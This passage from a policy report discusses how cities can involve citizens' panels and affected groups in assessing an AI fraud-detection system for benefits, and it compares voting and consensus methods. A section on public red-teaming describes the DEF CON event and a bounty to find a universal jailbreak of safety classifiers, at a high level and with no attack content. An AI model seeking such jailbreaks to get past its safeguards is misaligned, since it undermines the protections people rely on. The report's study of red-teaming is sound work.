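But reserved seats can change the result of a vote. For example, the city might give four of its 40 seats to people who need an interpreter. If all four vote against the software and the other 36 members split 20 to 16 in favour, the panel is tied at 20 each. If the four votes were weighted to match their group's 2% share of the population, 54% would be in favour. Both results are valid, and the city should publish both. The tie reflects a decision to hear more from people at greater risk, while the 54% estimates how a representative panel would have voted.

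Another option is for people who need an interpreter to hold a separate session before the panel starts, agree on what the panel must hear, and send two or three members to present it. They may speak more freely about false accusations among people who have faced them, and they don't have to keep up with a fast discussion in another language. The panel might listen politely and then disregard the group's points, so organizers could require it to answer each one in writing.

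### Payment and practical help

The British jurors each received £500 for five days, plus £25 for expenses. Belgian members each received €320 for six days, or about €53 a day. Fees came to £18,000 for the two British juries together and about €18,000 for the Belgian panel, not counting letters, venues, facilitators and interpreters. Paying members properly is therefore one of the cheaper ways to improve a panel. If benefit claimants take part, the city has to make sure the fee doesn't reduce their benefits.

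Paying jurors doesn't guarantee that they will attend. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels on an AI system that would share out electricity during a shortage. The organisers paid the jurors and held the sessions at weekends, yet of the 20 people they selected, 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the third. The Belgian panel lost only three of its 60 members. Its organisers telephoned everyone they selected, held online information sessions beforehand, provided childcare and hotel rooms for people from far away, and paid the fee only after the last weekend. It is unclear which of these measures made the difference, and people may have taken an invitation from the government more seriously than one from a research project.

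### Evidence and experts

Organisers can start from the members' questions or from a prepared case. In Belgium, members first watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications and said what they thought and felt. Experts answered their questions the next day. The organisers avoided an opening lecture because it would have framed all the later discussion. Starting from members' questions gives them control of the agenda but takes time, and it suits a panel that is free to choose its own topics.

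The British juries worked more like a trial. A statistician explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and a lawyer explained data protection law. Then one witness argued for putting accuracy first and another for putting explanations first. Jurors also watched interviews with people connected to each scenario. A three-person oversight panel reviewed the scenarios, witness briefs and slides for bias. This format suits a narrow question with two defensible sides. To use it, the city could invite the vendor to argue for the software, an advice charity to argue against it, and an independent statistician to explain the error rates.

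Members should also be able to request additional witnesses. Organizers cannot easily predict what a panel will want to know, and leaving a half-day free in the schedule is better than having the panel reach a conclusion with evidence missing.

### Facilitation, drafting and voting

Facilitators keep confident members from taking all the speaking time. City staff would be cheaper and would know the service, but claimants may not criticise the office in front of its employees, so most organisers hire outsiders. Hiring outsiders doesn't make the process independent if the client still gives the instructions. The Brussels researchers had professional facilitators run much of the jury to keep it neutral, but also told them to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should be used at all. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary".

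Members can write the conclusions themselves or approve a text that staff have drafted. Writing them takes longer but makes it harder for organisers to remove awkward points. The British jurors produced reports in their own words. Van der Veer and colleagues then analysed the themes separately, and acknowledge that they never asked the jurors whether the analysis reflected their views. In Belgium a group of experts commented on the draft during the last weekend. This can catch factual mistakes, but it also gives experts a second chance to influence the text. The Belgian organisers also tried using language models to summarise the discussions. The summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes but missed a few details. Software can now draft group statements as well.

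How a panel votes affects what the results reveal. Belgian members voted on whether each message should go into the report, and nearly all of them approved nearly every message. One member objected that a "polluter pays" rule for AI's energy use would be hard to apply, and another abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. Near-unanimity isn't very informative when the messages are broad. The British jurors voted anonymously on fixed options and could add up to three reasons, which produced disagreements that an outsider can count. For the fraud software, the panel could draft its conditions in open discussion and then vote on each one in private.

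### Publication

The organisers of the British juries put the scenarios, witness briefs, slides and jurors' reports online, so anyone can check what the jurors heard. According to the research centre HERC, jurors and policymakers also met in May 2019 to discuss what to do with the findings. The city should publish the same kinds of material, along with the vote counts, the dissenters' reasons and a dated reply.

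A panel shouldn't count on newspapers for publicity. Members of the Belgian panel were surprised by how little interest the media took in their work. In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, Davies reports seeing few journalists at the launch and recalls that the UK People's Panel on AI, which his organisation Connected by Data ran, had also failed to get the coverage it wanted.

### What the panels produced

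| Panel | Size and length | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK juries on explaining AI decisions, 2019 | Two juries of 18, five days each | Should AI explain its decisions if that makes them less accurate? | Votes on three systems in four settings |
| UK People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 people, in the week of the AI Safety Summit | How should society respond to AI? | General recommendations |
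| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people, six days | How should AI develop in Europe? | Nine key messages |
| Meta and Stanford forum, October 2024 | About 900 people in five countries, in small groups and plenaries | How should AI agents treat their users? | Ratings of 19 proposals |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people, four days | What should society and politicians do about AI? | 20 proposals |
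| Brussels jury, published 2026 | 20 selected, nine at the end, three days | How should AI share out electricity in a shortage? | Seven principles |

The British juries came closest to producing a criterion. Jurors chose between a system that was right 75% of the time and fully explained its decisions, one that was right 85% of the time and partly explained them, and one that was right 95% of the time and didn't explain them.

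| Setting | 75%, full explanation | 85%, partial explanation | 95%, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For the hiring filter, 27 of 36 jurors would give up at least ten points of accuracy to get some explanation. An assessor could therefore require that the filter be able to show rejected applicants which factors mattered. The two juries differed on how much explanation was needed. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle system, while in Manchester the votes split equally among all three. But only three jurors in Coventry and six in Manchester chose the most accurate system, which gave no explanation, so a majority of each jury wanted applicants to get at least some explanation.

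The findings needed more work before anyone could apply them. The accuracy figures were invented, and the ICO acknowledged that the findings "do not directly translate into advice for organisations" on what an explanation should contain. The ICO took from them the principle that explanations should depend on context and the idea of a list of explanation types. No juror wanted explanations in every context, so a rule requiring one for every AI decision would have gone against the jurors' views.

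Meta's 2024 forum also produced results that an assessor could check by using the product. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants preferred AI agents to let users actively choose whether the agent remembers their past behaviour, rather than having memory switched on by default. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing an answer. The limitation is that participants rated a list of proposals they had been given.

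The Belgian organisers had asked for a broad vision because they thought that detailed recommendations would soon be out of date and that citizens' expertise was "social and human, not technological". Most of the nine messages are therefore wishes, such as that AI should help people without replacing them. The panel did say that humans should be involved throughout high-risk decisions, for example on loans and medical diagnoses, and not only at the end. An assessor could check for that after defining what counts as involvement. The Swiss proposals are more concrete, but many, such as creating a federal AI office, are for legislators and can't be used to assess a product.

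The UK People's Panel followed the public events around the government's AI Safety Summit. Its members called for a global body to govern AI and for citizens to have a central role in British decisions about AI. The panel had 11 members, one week and no particular system to examine, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to have set a standard that an AI system must meet.

The Brussels jury is the most instructive failure because it did consider a specific use of AI. Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would reach decisions, but the researchers couldn't answer because the system was only an idea. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the jury's list of principles looks much like the expert-written ones they had hoped to improve on. Its first principle requires the system to guarantee everyone's primary needs, which may be impossible in a shortage. Another principle,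 that the system must not cut off anyone's supply "without validation of the situation", is more useful because a system can be tested against it once someone decides who does the validating and how quickly.

Panels seem to produce usable criteria when they have a real or realistic system, a choice in which every option gives something up, and numbers attached to the options. The city could offer its panel three settings for the software, based on 10,000 claims of which 200 are fraudulent:

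- a cautious setting that catches 100 frauds and wrongly flags 200 honest claims;
- a middle setting that catches 140 and wrongly flags 700;
- an aggressive setting that catches 160 and wrongly flags 1,600.

Choosing the middle setting would mean accepting up to five wrongly flagged claimants for each fraud the software finds. The panel should also be free to reject all three settings.

### Whether members understand and change their minds

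The best evidence comes from Meta's 2024 forum because it had a control group. About 1,000 people in the same five countries answered the same surveys before and after the forum but didn't join the discussions. If an opinion shifts by 15 points among participants and by 3 points in the control group, about 12 points of the participants' shift are probably due to the forum.

Participants learned more about some factual aspects of AI but still found technical questions difficult, such as why models produce false statements. Afterwards, fewer agreed that AI will make people feel less lonely, and more agreed that AI agents help people to be creative. In several countries they became considerably more positive about AI's benefits. Stanford's researchers have a stake in the method, as James Fishkin, who devised this form of polling, is one of the analysts. He also contributed to the study of the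 2023 forum by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The series continued with a forum on AI wearables in November 2025. For the US report, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) again measured knowledge gains and compared participants with a control group.

Smaller panels offer weaker evidence of the same effect. The Belgian members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. There was no control group, and the employment answers seem at odds with the panel's own written warning of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. In an essay on the website of the anti-poverty charity JRF, the People's Panel's organisers write that members grew more hopeful once they had seen what current systems could not do.

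A city should use a short factual test, rather than greater optimism, to judge whether its panel has understood. People might become more positive because they have learned something, or because they have spent several pleasant days with AI enthusiasts. If members can't say afterwards how many honest claimants the middle setting flags, their vote for that setting doesn't mean much.

### The objection that organisers steer the result

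Whoever chooses the experts, the documents and the question has considerable influence over the answer, a complaint critics have also made about the EU's own citizens' panels. The AI panels provide some evidence for it. The Brussels jury heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, but not from members of local energy-sharing groups, who have experience of dividing up electricity. This was partly for practical reasons and partly, the researchers concede, because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

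An AI research centre hosted the Swiss assembly, whose proposals included long-term funding for research. The survey had already found high trust in universities, so the proposal doesn't show that anyone pushed for it, but a host that didn't do research would have avoided the question of influence.

Even the British juries, which took more precautions than most, had this problem. In the health scenarios, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For hiring and criminal justice, jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. The choice of witnesses might therefore explain some of the difference between the votes on health and the votes on the other scenarios. The ICO accepted that its wording may also have encouraged jurors to think about the majority who get a correct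 decision. A system that is right 95% of the time still misdiagnoses 50 patients in every 1,000. Some industry participants who saw the results doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined themselves among those 50. Some specialists regard the choice between accuracy and explanations as artificial, because a simple model can sometimes be as accurate as a complex one.

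Every way of asking the public involves some steering, and a survey respondent has much less time to notice a loaded question than a juror does. In practice, organizers can make the steering visible and test how much it matters. An oversight group that includes an opponent of the software can approve the witness list, and the city can publish the list before the panel meets.

Two panels that hear different witnesses would provide a stronger test of whether the witnesses decide the result. Both British juries heard the same people, so their agreement can't show that other witnesses would have led to the same votes. The city could split its 40 members into two groups of 20, give both the same figures, and let the vendor choose the witnesses for one group and the advice charity choose them for the other. If both groups choose the middle setting, the witnesses probably didn't decide the result.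 If the groups differ, the city should publish both results, but the witnesses may not be the reason, since Coventry and Manchester split differently on the hiring filter after hearing identical evidence.

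## Working with affected groups

A panel can tell the city how many wrongly flagged claimants its residents will tolerate, but few panel members will know what a wrong flag does to a household, so an assessor who doesn't ask claimants has to guess. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing how very large online platforms affect fundamental rights, asks how serious a person's financial loss is and whether it can be reversed. The answers depend partly on the person's resilience, and the paper acknowledges relying on assumptions about resilience because it is hard to assess without knowing the people concerned in detail. The benefits office would get better information by spending an hour with someone who has lost a payment.

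The methods for reaching affected people differ in how much time they take and what assessors can learn from them. The hours below are rough planning estimates for the city's fraud software, not measurements from past exercises.

| Method | Time per participant | Staff time | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 interviews | 1 hour | 80 hours | What happened after your payment stopped? |
| One workshop for 15 people | 4 hours | 60 hours | Which harms matter most, and what would reduce them? |
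| Three meetings with a union or association | 6 hours, plus reading | 20 hours | Which problems keep coming up, and how will staff use the scores? |
| Joint assessment with eight outsiders | 20 hours | 200 hours | What should the assessment conclude? |
| Field test with 60 people | 1 to 2 hours | 150 hours | Can people understand the letter and clear themselves in time? |

### Interviews

Interviews are best for learning about consequences, especially ones that people would be embarrassed to describe in a group. They usually reveal common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If a problem has happened to one claimant in five, ten interviews with randomly chosen claimants have an 89% chance of including someone who has experienced it. If it has happened to one in twenty, the chance is only 40%, and the office would need about 60 interviews for a 95% chance.

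An interview can also test part of a system. Researchers working with 412 Food Rescue, an American non-profit, developed an algorithm for matching donated food with recipient organisations. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, by Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, describes the researchers' one-hour sessions, in which people went through a screen explaining the algorithm's suggestions and then answered questions about it. Participants included staff, volunteers, and representatives of the donor and recipient organisations. The algorithm had to trade fairness against efficiency, and the researchers wanted everyone affected by that trade-off to help settle it. A later survey of participatory projects rated this one highly because participants were paid and involved repeatedly, but noted that it took a lot of resources.

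Being interviewed is riskier for benefit claimants than for a food charity's volunteers. A claimant who mentions two weeks on a friend's sofa may reveal an unreported change of address to the benefits office. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), the proposal that HUDERIA grew out of, tells project teams to assess beforehand whether taking part could put vulnerable people at risk. If it could, the office can ask an advice charity to hold the interviews, keep the names to itself, and pass on only the findings. This protects people better than a promise of confidentiality from the office, which may have a legal duty to act on what it hears. People in a very small group may still be identifiable without their names, so the charity should combine their accounts before sharing them.

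### Workshops

Workshops let people compare experiences and decide which problems matter most. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich, including Ullstein, have held dialogues with citizens of Nigeria, Japan, India, Bolivia, Mexico and Germany about generative AI and software that analyses faces. Participants mapped the possible consequences of a technology, chose the good and bad ones most worth discussing, and evaluated their effects. In a workshop on the fraud software, claimants might start with twenty possible harms and find that weeks without rent money during an investigation worry them more than the false accusation itself.

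Recruiting participants can be the hardest part of working with affected groups. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) is a candid account of recruiting for a series of workshops on equity in AI. The 2022 assurance framework advises teams to look for existing networks and community groups, and to ask stakeholders what makes it hard to take part. The benefits office might learn that a lunchtime session at a food bank would attract people who would not come to the town hall in the evening.

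Many workshops also depend on unpaid work. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), which presents a toolkit called HEAT for teams building high-risk systems, encourages those teams to pay outside stakeholders for their time and warns against token participation. When the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) tested its engagement method with the chat platform Discord, the company paid for travel, the venue and catering, and compensated online participants, according to ECNL's *From theory to practice*. ECNL took no money from Discord and funded its own work with grants from two foundations, so the people running the sessions didn't depend on the company for their income. A small town may struggle to find a foundation willing to pay for the same arrangement.

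Even when people are paid for their time, it may still be unclear who will benefit from what they produce. In one translation project, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries helped create data and benchmarks for over 30 African languages. They had no formal training, and some organised their own sessions to translate texts together. Researchers praised the project for giving participants real control over the data, but warned that companies could profit from the openly available results without supporting the communities that made them. A deployer should therefore agree with participants beforehand on who may reuse their contributions.

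### Unions and associations

Trade unions were among the first organisations to demand a say in the design of workplace technology. In 1970s Scandinavia, researchers worked with unions so that workers could use their skills to shape new systems. The approach became widely known through a 1981 project called UTOPIA. But Ullstein and colleagues cite critics who found in 1992 that workers and unions had not sufficiently accepted the approach and that it had made little difference in most workplaces.

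The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to negotiate with them. National law can go further. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees, and the council can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI. This gives employees' representatives bargaining power and independent advice, which people claiming benefits rarely have.

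In the benefits office, the staff union could explain whether caseworkers would have time to check a score and whether managers would punish them for ignoring it. The union would be a poor source on how claimants experience an investigation, so the city could ask migrant organisations about that. An organisation that has handled hundreds of cases will notice patterns that no single claimant could see. ECNL's training module *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* suggests that migrant organisations can point out language barriers, mismatched documents and informal housing that may lead to false accusations.

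Knowing about people's problems doesn't give an organisation authority to accept a compromise for them. In the food project, Ullstein and colleagues list representatives of the recipient organisations but don't mention the people who would eat the food. The city should ask each organisation how it learned its members' views and when it last consulted them, and invite it to bring some members. The city can then show a summary to claimants with no connection to the organisation. If they disagree with the organisation on an important point, the assessment should record both views.

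Deployers also tend to return to organisations they already know. BSR's *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement*, a consultancy's guide for companies working with generative AI, lists the number of potential stakeholders among the main difficulties. Even a large exercise can end with only a few participants. The Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI surveyed 1,000 Americans about the risks of language models, and six of them attended a follow-up meeting with the company. The survey sample was demographically representative, but six people are too few to represent it, and none of the 1,000 could speak for users in other countries.

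Recruiting through several channels, as the African translation project did, reaches people the usual organisations don't know. Small organisations can also share the work. In Spain, 17 of them take part in debates on AI regulation through the coalition IA Ciudadana, according to CECU (2025). A coalition makes it easier for its members to respond to repeated requests, but a deployer that hears only an agreed position may miss disagreements among the members. City departments could make fewer requests by sharing notes from earlier meetings, with participants' permission, and could pay organisations for staff time.

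### PaFRIA

Affected people help write a joint impact assessment instead of supplying evidence for officials to interpret. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which Ullstein and three colleagues in Munich published in February 2026, sets out a participatory version of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

The team refined the process over repeated rounds of work with deployers, affected end-users and experts. This work revealed six clusters of tensions, which the team translated into principles for designing a participatory FRIA. In the benefits office, for example, an official might want a form that takes two afternoons to complete, while a claimant who has been falsely accused might want to discuss whether the office should use the software at all.

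In an earlier analysis of the AI Act, Ullstein and colleagues found 29 passages with obligations where stakeholders could supply knowledge that the provider or deployer lacks. Their examples from Article 27 include identifying affected groups, assessing the harms to them, and developing ways to complain. Claimants could tell the benefits office that people who share an address belong on the list of affected groups, or that a complaints line closing at 4 p.m. is useless to shift workers.

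Some of the 29 passages concern providers and involve harder choices. Ullstein and colleagues suggest that affected people, their representatives and experts could help decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and how much remaining risk is acceptable. Standards committees are now trying to answer these questions. A provider could ask claimants the same questions while it can still change the product.

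Developing PaFRIA with deployers and affected people is a good way to find confusing or impractical steps, but it is weaker evidence that the process protects people's rights. To test that, researchers would need to compare PaFRIA with an ordinary desk-based assessment. Two teams could assess the same fraud software, one using PaFRIA and the other working without outsiders, and seal their lists of expected harms. After a year, the researchers could check which list better matched the complaints and successful appeals, and whether the office using the software had acted on either list. PaFRIA appeared nine months before the European Commission's draft template, so deployers will have to fit its results into a form that didn't exist when the PaFRIA team designed the process.

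### The ECNL and Danish Institute guide

The December 2025 guide from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights focuses more on the decision that follows an assessment. ECNL says a FRIA must inform the decision to deploy a system, "not merely justify" it afterwards. The research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the ethicist Michele Loi contributed extensively to the guide's questionnaire, and experts from universities and a national human rights institute also advised.

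The guide has five phases, but the fifth, consultation with affected groups, runs alongside the other four.

| Phase | What the benefits office does | What claimants could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Decides who will carry out the assessment, whom to consult and what resources they need | Add missing groups and questions |
| Assessing and mitigating impacts | Uses scenarios to identify harms, rates their severity and likelihood, and plans safeguards | Describe likely harms and judge whether the safeguards would work |
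| Deployment decision and public reporting | Decides whether the remaining risks are proportionate and publishes a summary | Check that the summary reports their objections accurately |
| Monitoring and review | Checks the safeguards in use and updates the assessment | Report new harms and failed safeguards |

ECNL's training module recommends involving people before and during the assessment, while the deployer is designing safeguards, and after completion. It doesn't list the deployment decision itself as a stage for involving them. Participants can therefore influence the evidence and the safeguards, but officials still decide whether to deploy the system. The module partly makes up for this by asking whether the assessment considered using no AI and whether its results shaped the final decision. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute also suggests checking whether the assessment team has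 a mandate to advise against deployment.

The guide and PaFRIA could complement each other, because the guide is more explicit about when a public authority should stop, while PaFRIA's development included the affected people who would have to use it. *How to operationalise fundamental rights protections in the AI Act* describes plans for a workshop at the privacy conference CPDP where campaigners, academics, regulators and governments would test whether a draft FRIA method is practical, including whether deployers could easily judge the severity and likelihood of harm. Experts at such a workshop can identify confusing instructions, but they can't show what a benefits office will do when an assessment threatens a contract it has already signed.

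### Trade secrecy

Outsiders can't contribute much to an assessment if the vendor won't explain its product. Ullstein and colleagues cite research showing that the AI Act gives academics and civil society no right to the data they need for an independent audit. The public database of AI systems will also have gaps. According to ECNL, banks and insurers don't have to publish the results of their fundamental rights impact assessments, and entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control will be in a section that only the Commission and national authorities can see.

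For systems that public bodies use, ECNL recommends requesting information directly from the deployer under freedom of information law. Campaigners can request the FRIA, meeting minutes and procurement documents. If the authority refuses, they can ask for a version with the secret parts removed, appeal, and then involve an oversight body or journalists. A partial document may be enough to show whether the authority considered a given group, even if it doesn't describe the software's code.

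This route is slow and doesn't apply to most private companies. A city that negotiates inspection rights before it buys the software can extend those rights to outsiders. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) sensibly suggests that worker representatives and affected communities should receive enough information to test whether safeguards operate in practice. For the fraud software, they would need to know the types of data it uses, its error rates for different groups, and the rules for stopping a payment, but they wouldn't need the source code.

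Vendors sometimes offer to show more to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. That may suit an expert adviser, but a representative who can't tell other claimants about a serious fault can't represent them properly. The agreement should therefore list the details that must stay secret and leave participants free to discuss harms and error rates. For example, vendors can reasonably object to publishing the exact pattern that triggers a fraud check, because dishonest claimants could use it to avoid detection.

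### Public red-teaming

Another way around secrecy is to let outsiders test a system without seeing inside it. In public red-teaming, the organiser invites people to provoke bad outputs, such as dangerous instructions from a chatbot. The best-known early event was at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, where about 2,200 people tried to provoke such outputs from several companies' language models. An event six months later in Tulsa's historically Black Greenwood district was less adversarial. Participants attacked AI systems but also tried out how the systems might be used in Black residents' lives.

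Anthropic's test of its "constitutional classifiers", filters meant to stop its models from giving dangerous answers, shows what a tightly defined exercise can measure. Ullstein and colleagues report that the company recruited 405 participants through HackerOne, a platform for security researchers. They included academics, professional testers and motivated newcomers. They tried to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting past the filters on a whole set of forbidden questions. An answer counted as a failure of the filters if it scored at least half as well as one from a model trained only to be helpful. A successful participant could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic reported that 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and that none found a universal jailbreak.

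The result is good evidence that the filters were hard to break at the time, but it provides little information about what the public considers harmful, because Anthropic chose the forbidden questions. Ullstein and colleagues question whether such exercises are participation or just outsourced technical work. The bounty also rewarded success rather than time. That may suit security professionals who enter many contests, but benefit claimants should be paid the same whether or not they find a fault.

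The benefits office could adapt the method by asking 40 claimants to make up five unusual claims each that an honest person might file. Someone who works irregular shifts might describe three very different monthly incomes, and someone who has recently left a partner might list two addresses. The office would run the 200 claims through a test copy of the software and show the claimants which ones it flagged. The claimants should use invented details so that nothing they submit can affect their own payments.

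If the software flagged 60 of these 200 claims, the city would know which honest situations the software wrongly flags. The city couldn't conclude that the software wrongly flags 30% of honest claimants, because the testers would have chosen difficult cases. To estimate the rate in normal use, the city would have to test a random sample of ordinary claims.

### Field tests

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, explain how red-teaming and field testing fit together. Red-teaming identifies ways a system can fail, and field testing shows to what extent those failures occur in normal use. Benchmarks usually give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its immediate answers. This makes models easy to compare, but it doesn't show how people interpret an answer, what they do next, or how their behaviour changes over time. *Reality Check* is a position paper that argues for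 field tests but does not measure how many extra problems they find.

In a scenario-based field test, people use a system to complete a realistic task while evaluators record what happens. The US standards agency NIST combined this method with model tests and red-teaming in a pilot programme called ARIA. One of its scenarios was a meal planner, where a readable answer might still be unsuitable for a person's diet.

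For the fraud software, the most useful scenario might begin after the software makes its decision. Under the middle setting the panel considered, the software wrongly flags 700 honest claims. An accuracy test counts those errors but doesn't measure what happens to the 700 people afterward, which depends on whether they understand the letter, find the right documents and reply before the deadline.

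The office could send a mock letter to 60 people who have claimed benefits and give them ten days to respond. Suppose 15 fail to send what is required. If real claimants failed at the same 25% rate, and the office stopped payments to anyone who didn't respond properly, 175 of the 700 honest claimants would lose money. With only 60 testers, the plausible range is about 110 to 260. Even 110 would be reason to rewrite the letter or have a caseworker phone people before stopping a payment, and neither change requires better software.

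The 60 testers should include people with limited English, people without a computer, and others likely to find the letter difficult. If the office recruits extra testers from these groups, it has to weight the results before estimating a rate for all claimants. Volunteers may behave differently when no real money is at stake. They might ignore a mock letter that they would answer if it threatened their rent, or handle it calmly when a real accusation would make them panic. The office should therefore compare the test results with what happens to the first real claimants the software flags, while a caseworker can still prevent any payment from stopping.

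## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

The panel's votes on the fraud software, the claimants' list of harms and the staff union's comments may well conflict. Suppose most panel members would let the office stop a payment as soon as the software flags a claim, most claimants want a caseworker to call first, and the union says its members have no time for the calls. The contract can contain only one rule, and the way the city combines these views can determine which. The city should therefore publish its method before anyone votes, while nobody knows whom the method will favour.

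### Ways to settle a disagreement

| Rule | How it would work for the fraud software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 21 of 40 panel members can approve a condition | The majority may bear none of the errors |
| Supermajority | Approval takes two-thirds, or 27 of 40 | 14 members can block a change that most people want |
| Ranking | Members put the options in order and a formula combines the orders | Different formulas can pick different winners |
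| Negotiated text | Members and claimants revise a condition until nobody strongly objects | Vague wording can hide the disagreement |
| Recorded dissent | The report prints the minority's reasons beside the decision | The minority still loses |
| Rights veto | A named body can block a condition that infringes a listed right | Someone must decide which objections concern a right |

The effect of a supermajority rule depends on what happens when a vote falls short. If the city needs a two-thirds vote to buy the software, 14 members can block the purchase, but if it needs a two-thirds vote to remove the software at renewal, 14 members can keep it in use. The city can avoid this reversal by requiring a two-thirds vote to keep the software at each renewal.

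Negotiation works best when the two sides care about different things. The union may not have time to call about all 840 claims that the middle setting flags, but claimants may care most about households that would miss the rent, so the office could call those first. The risk is that everyone agrees to a text because each side reads it differently. The AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy is an example.

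Recording dissent takes almost no effort and lets the city check the minority's objections later. If the minority argues that shift workers will miss the deadline for replying, the city can count at renewal how many missed it.

A veto is the strongest protection for people who are always outvoted. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij et al., 2026) mentions research in voting theory on letting large, like-minded groups of dissatisfied voters block a proposal. But the 2% of residents who need an interpreter would never be numerous enough to do so, so a veto that protects rights should depend on the reason for it rather than the group's size. The city could give the veto to its ombudsman, list the grounds in advance (such as discrimination or loss of a basic income without a hearing), and require a written explanation. Without such limits, the holder could use the veto to bargain over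 unrelated matters.

### How majority voting can go in a circle

Suppose three panel members rank three priorities for the software.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Accuracy | Explanation | Human review |
| Ben | Explanation | Human review | Accuracy |
| Chloe | Human review | Accuracy | Explanation |

Majority votes can fail to give a group a consistent order of priorities, even when each member has one. Ana and Chloe prefer accuracy to explanation, so accuracy wins that vote 2 to 1. Ana and Ben prefer explanation to human review, so explanation wins 2 to 1. But Ben and Chloe prefer human review to accuracy, so human review also wins 2 to 1.

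The chair can then decide the result by choosing the order of the votes, because the priority left until the last vote wins. If the first vote is between accuracy and explanation, accuracy wins and then loses to human review. If the first vote is between explanation and human review, explanation wins and then loses to accuracy.

The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. It is not very common. If every possible ranking is equally likely, three voters choosing among three options produce a circle about 6% of the time, rising towards 9% with more voters. No formula removes the problem entirely. Some ranking methods break a circle by ignoring the narrowest majority, but here all three majorities are equally narrow. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always meet a few modest conditions,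 such as giving nobody the power to dictate the result and letting the group's order of two options depend only on how people rank those two.

Majority preferences don't form circles when the options lie along one scale and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The cautious, middle and aggressive settings probably fit this pattern, but accuracy, explanation and human review don't. The city can therefore use a majority vote more safely to settle the error rates than to settle its priorities.

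Even on a single scale, counting only first choices can mislead. In the British juries' vote on software for choosing offenders for rehabilitation, full explanation came first with 15 votes, ahead of the middle system with 13. But if the eight jurors who chose the most accurate system had the middle one as their second choice, it would have beaten full explanation by 21 to 15 in a head-to-head vote. Asking jurors to rank the three systems would have shown whether they did, and would have taken perhaps a minute each.

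### Finding statements that every group accepts

The Computational Democracy Project maintains Polis, open-source software for finding agreement between groups instead of picking a winner. Participants write short statements and respond to other people's with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Blair and colleagues describe how the software then fills in missing votes with each statement's average, places people who voted alike close together on a flat map, and divides the map into opinion groups. Polis has informed national policy on ride-hailing in Taiwan.

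The software then scores each statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the method, which estimates for each group the chance that a random member agrees:

(1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

The score is the product of these estimates across all groups. The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes an estimate of one half and prevent division by zero.

Suppose 100 residents vote on two statements and fall into groups of 80 and 20. Statement X would let the office stop a payment as soon as the software flags a claim. Statement Y would require a caseworker to speak to the claimant first.

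| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72 | 4 | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement X comes first in a count of all the votes, but Polis ranks Y first because only a fifth of the smaller group accepts X, while 70% of each group supports Y. The formula is designed to ignore the size of each group, so that even one small, united group can keep a statement from scoring well and large groups can't get their way by size alone.

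This method works well for finding conditions that nearly everyone can accept. It works less well when the city has to choose, because every option may score badly, and the current practice then continues by default. It also gives a fifth of the participants as much influence as the other four-fifths, which is easier to defend if that fifth stands to lose its income than if it merely dislikes the office.

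Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in Libya, uses the lowest approval rate in any group as the score. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) forms these groups by characteristics such as age, religion and political party, though it notes that groups based on voting behaviour would also work. In the example above, X would score 0.2 and Y 0.7, so the order is the same as in Polis.

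The two methods can rank statements differently, as Blair and colleagues show with a group of 70, a group of 30 and two statements that each have 60 supporters. The first statement has 60% support in both groups. Everyone in the smaller group supports the second, but only 30 of the 70 people in the larger group do. Without the added 1 and 2, Polis scores the first statement 0.36 and the second about 0.43, so it ranks the statement that most of the larger group doesn't support higher. The lowest-rate rule ranks the first statement higher. For the fraud software, the lowest-rate rule is easier to explain to residents, and "at least 60% of every group agreed" means more to them than "the score was 0.36".

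### Where the score can mislead

Scores from two Polis conversations aren't comparable if they have different numbers of groups. Support of 70% in every group gives a score of about 0.49 with two groups and 0.24 with four. The Computational Democracy Project also warns that the result can vary a lot with how the software draws the groups.

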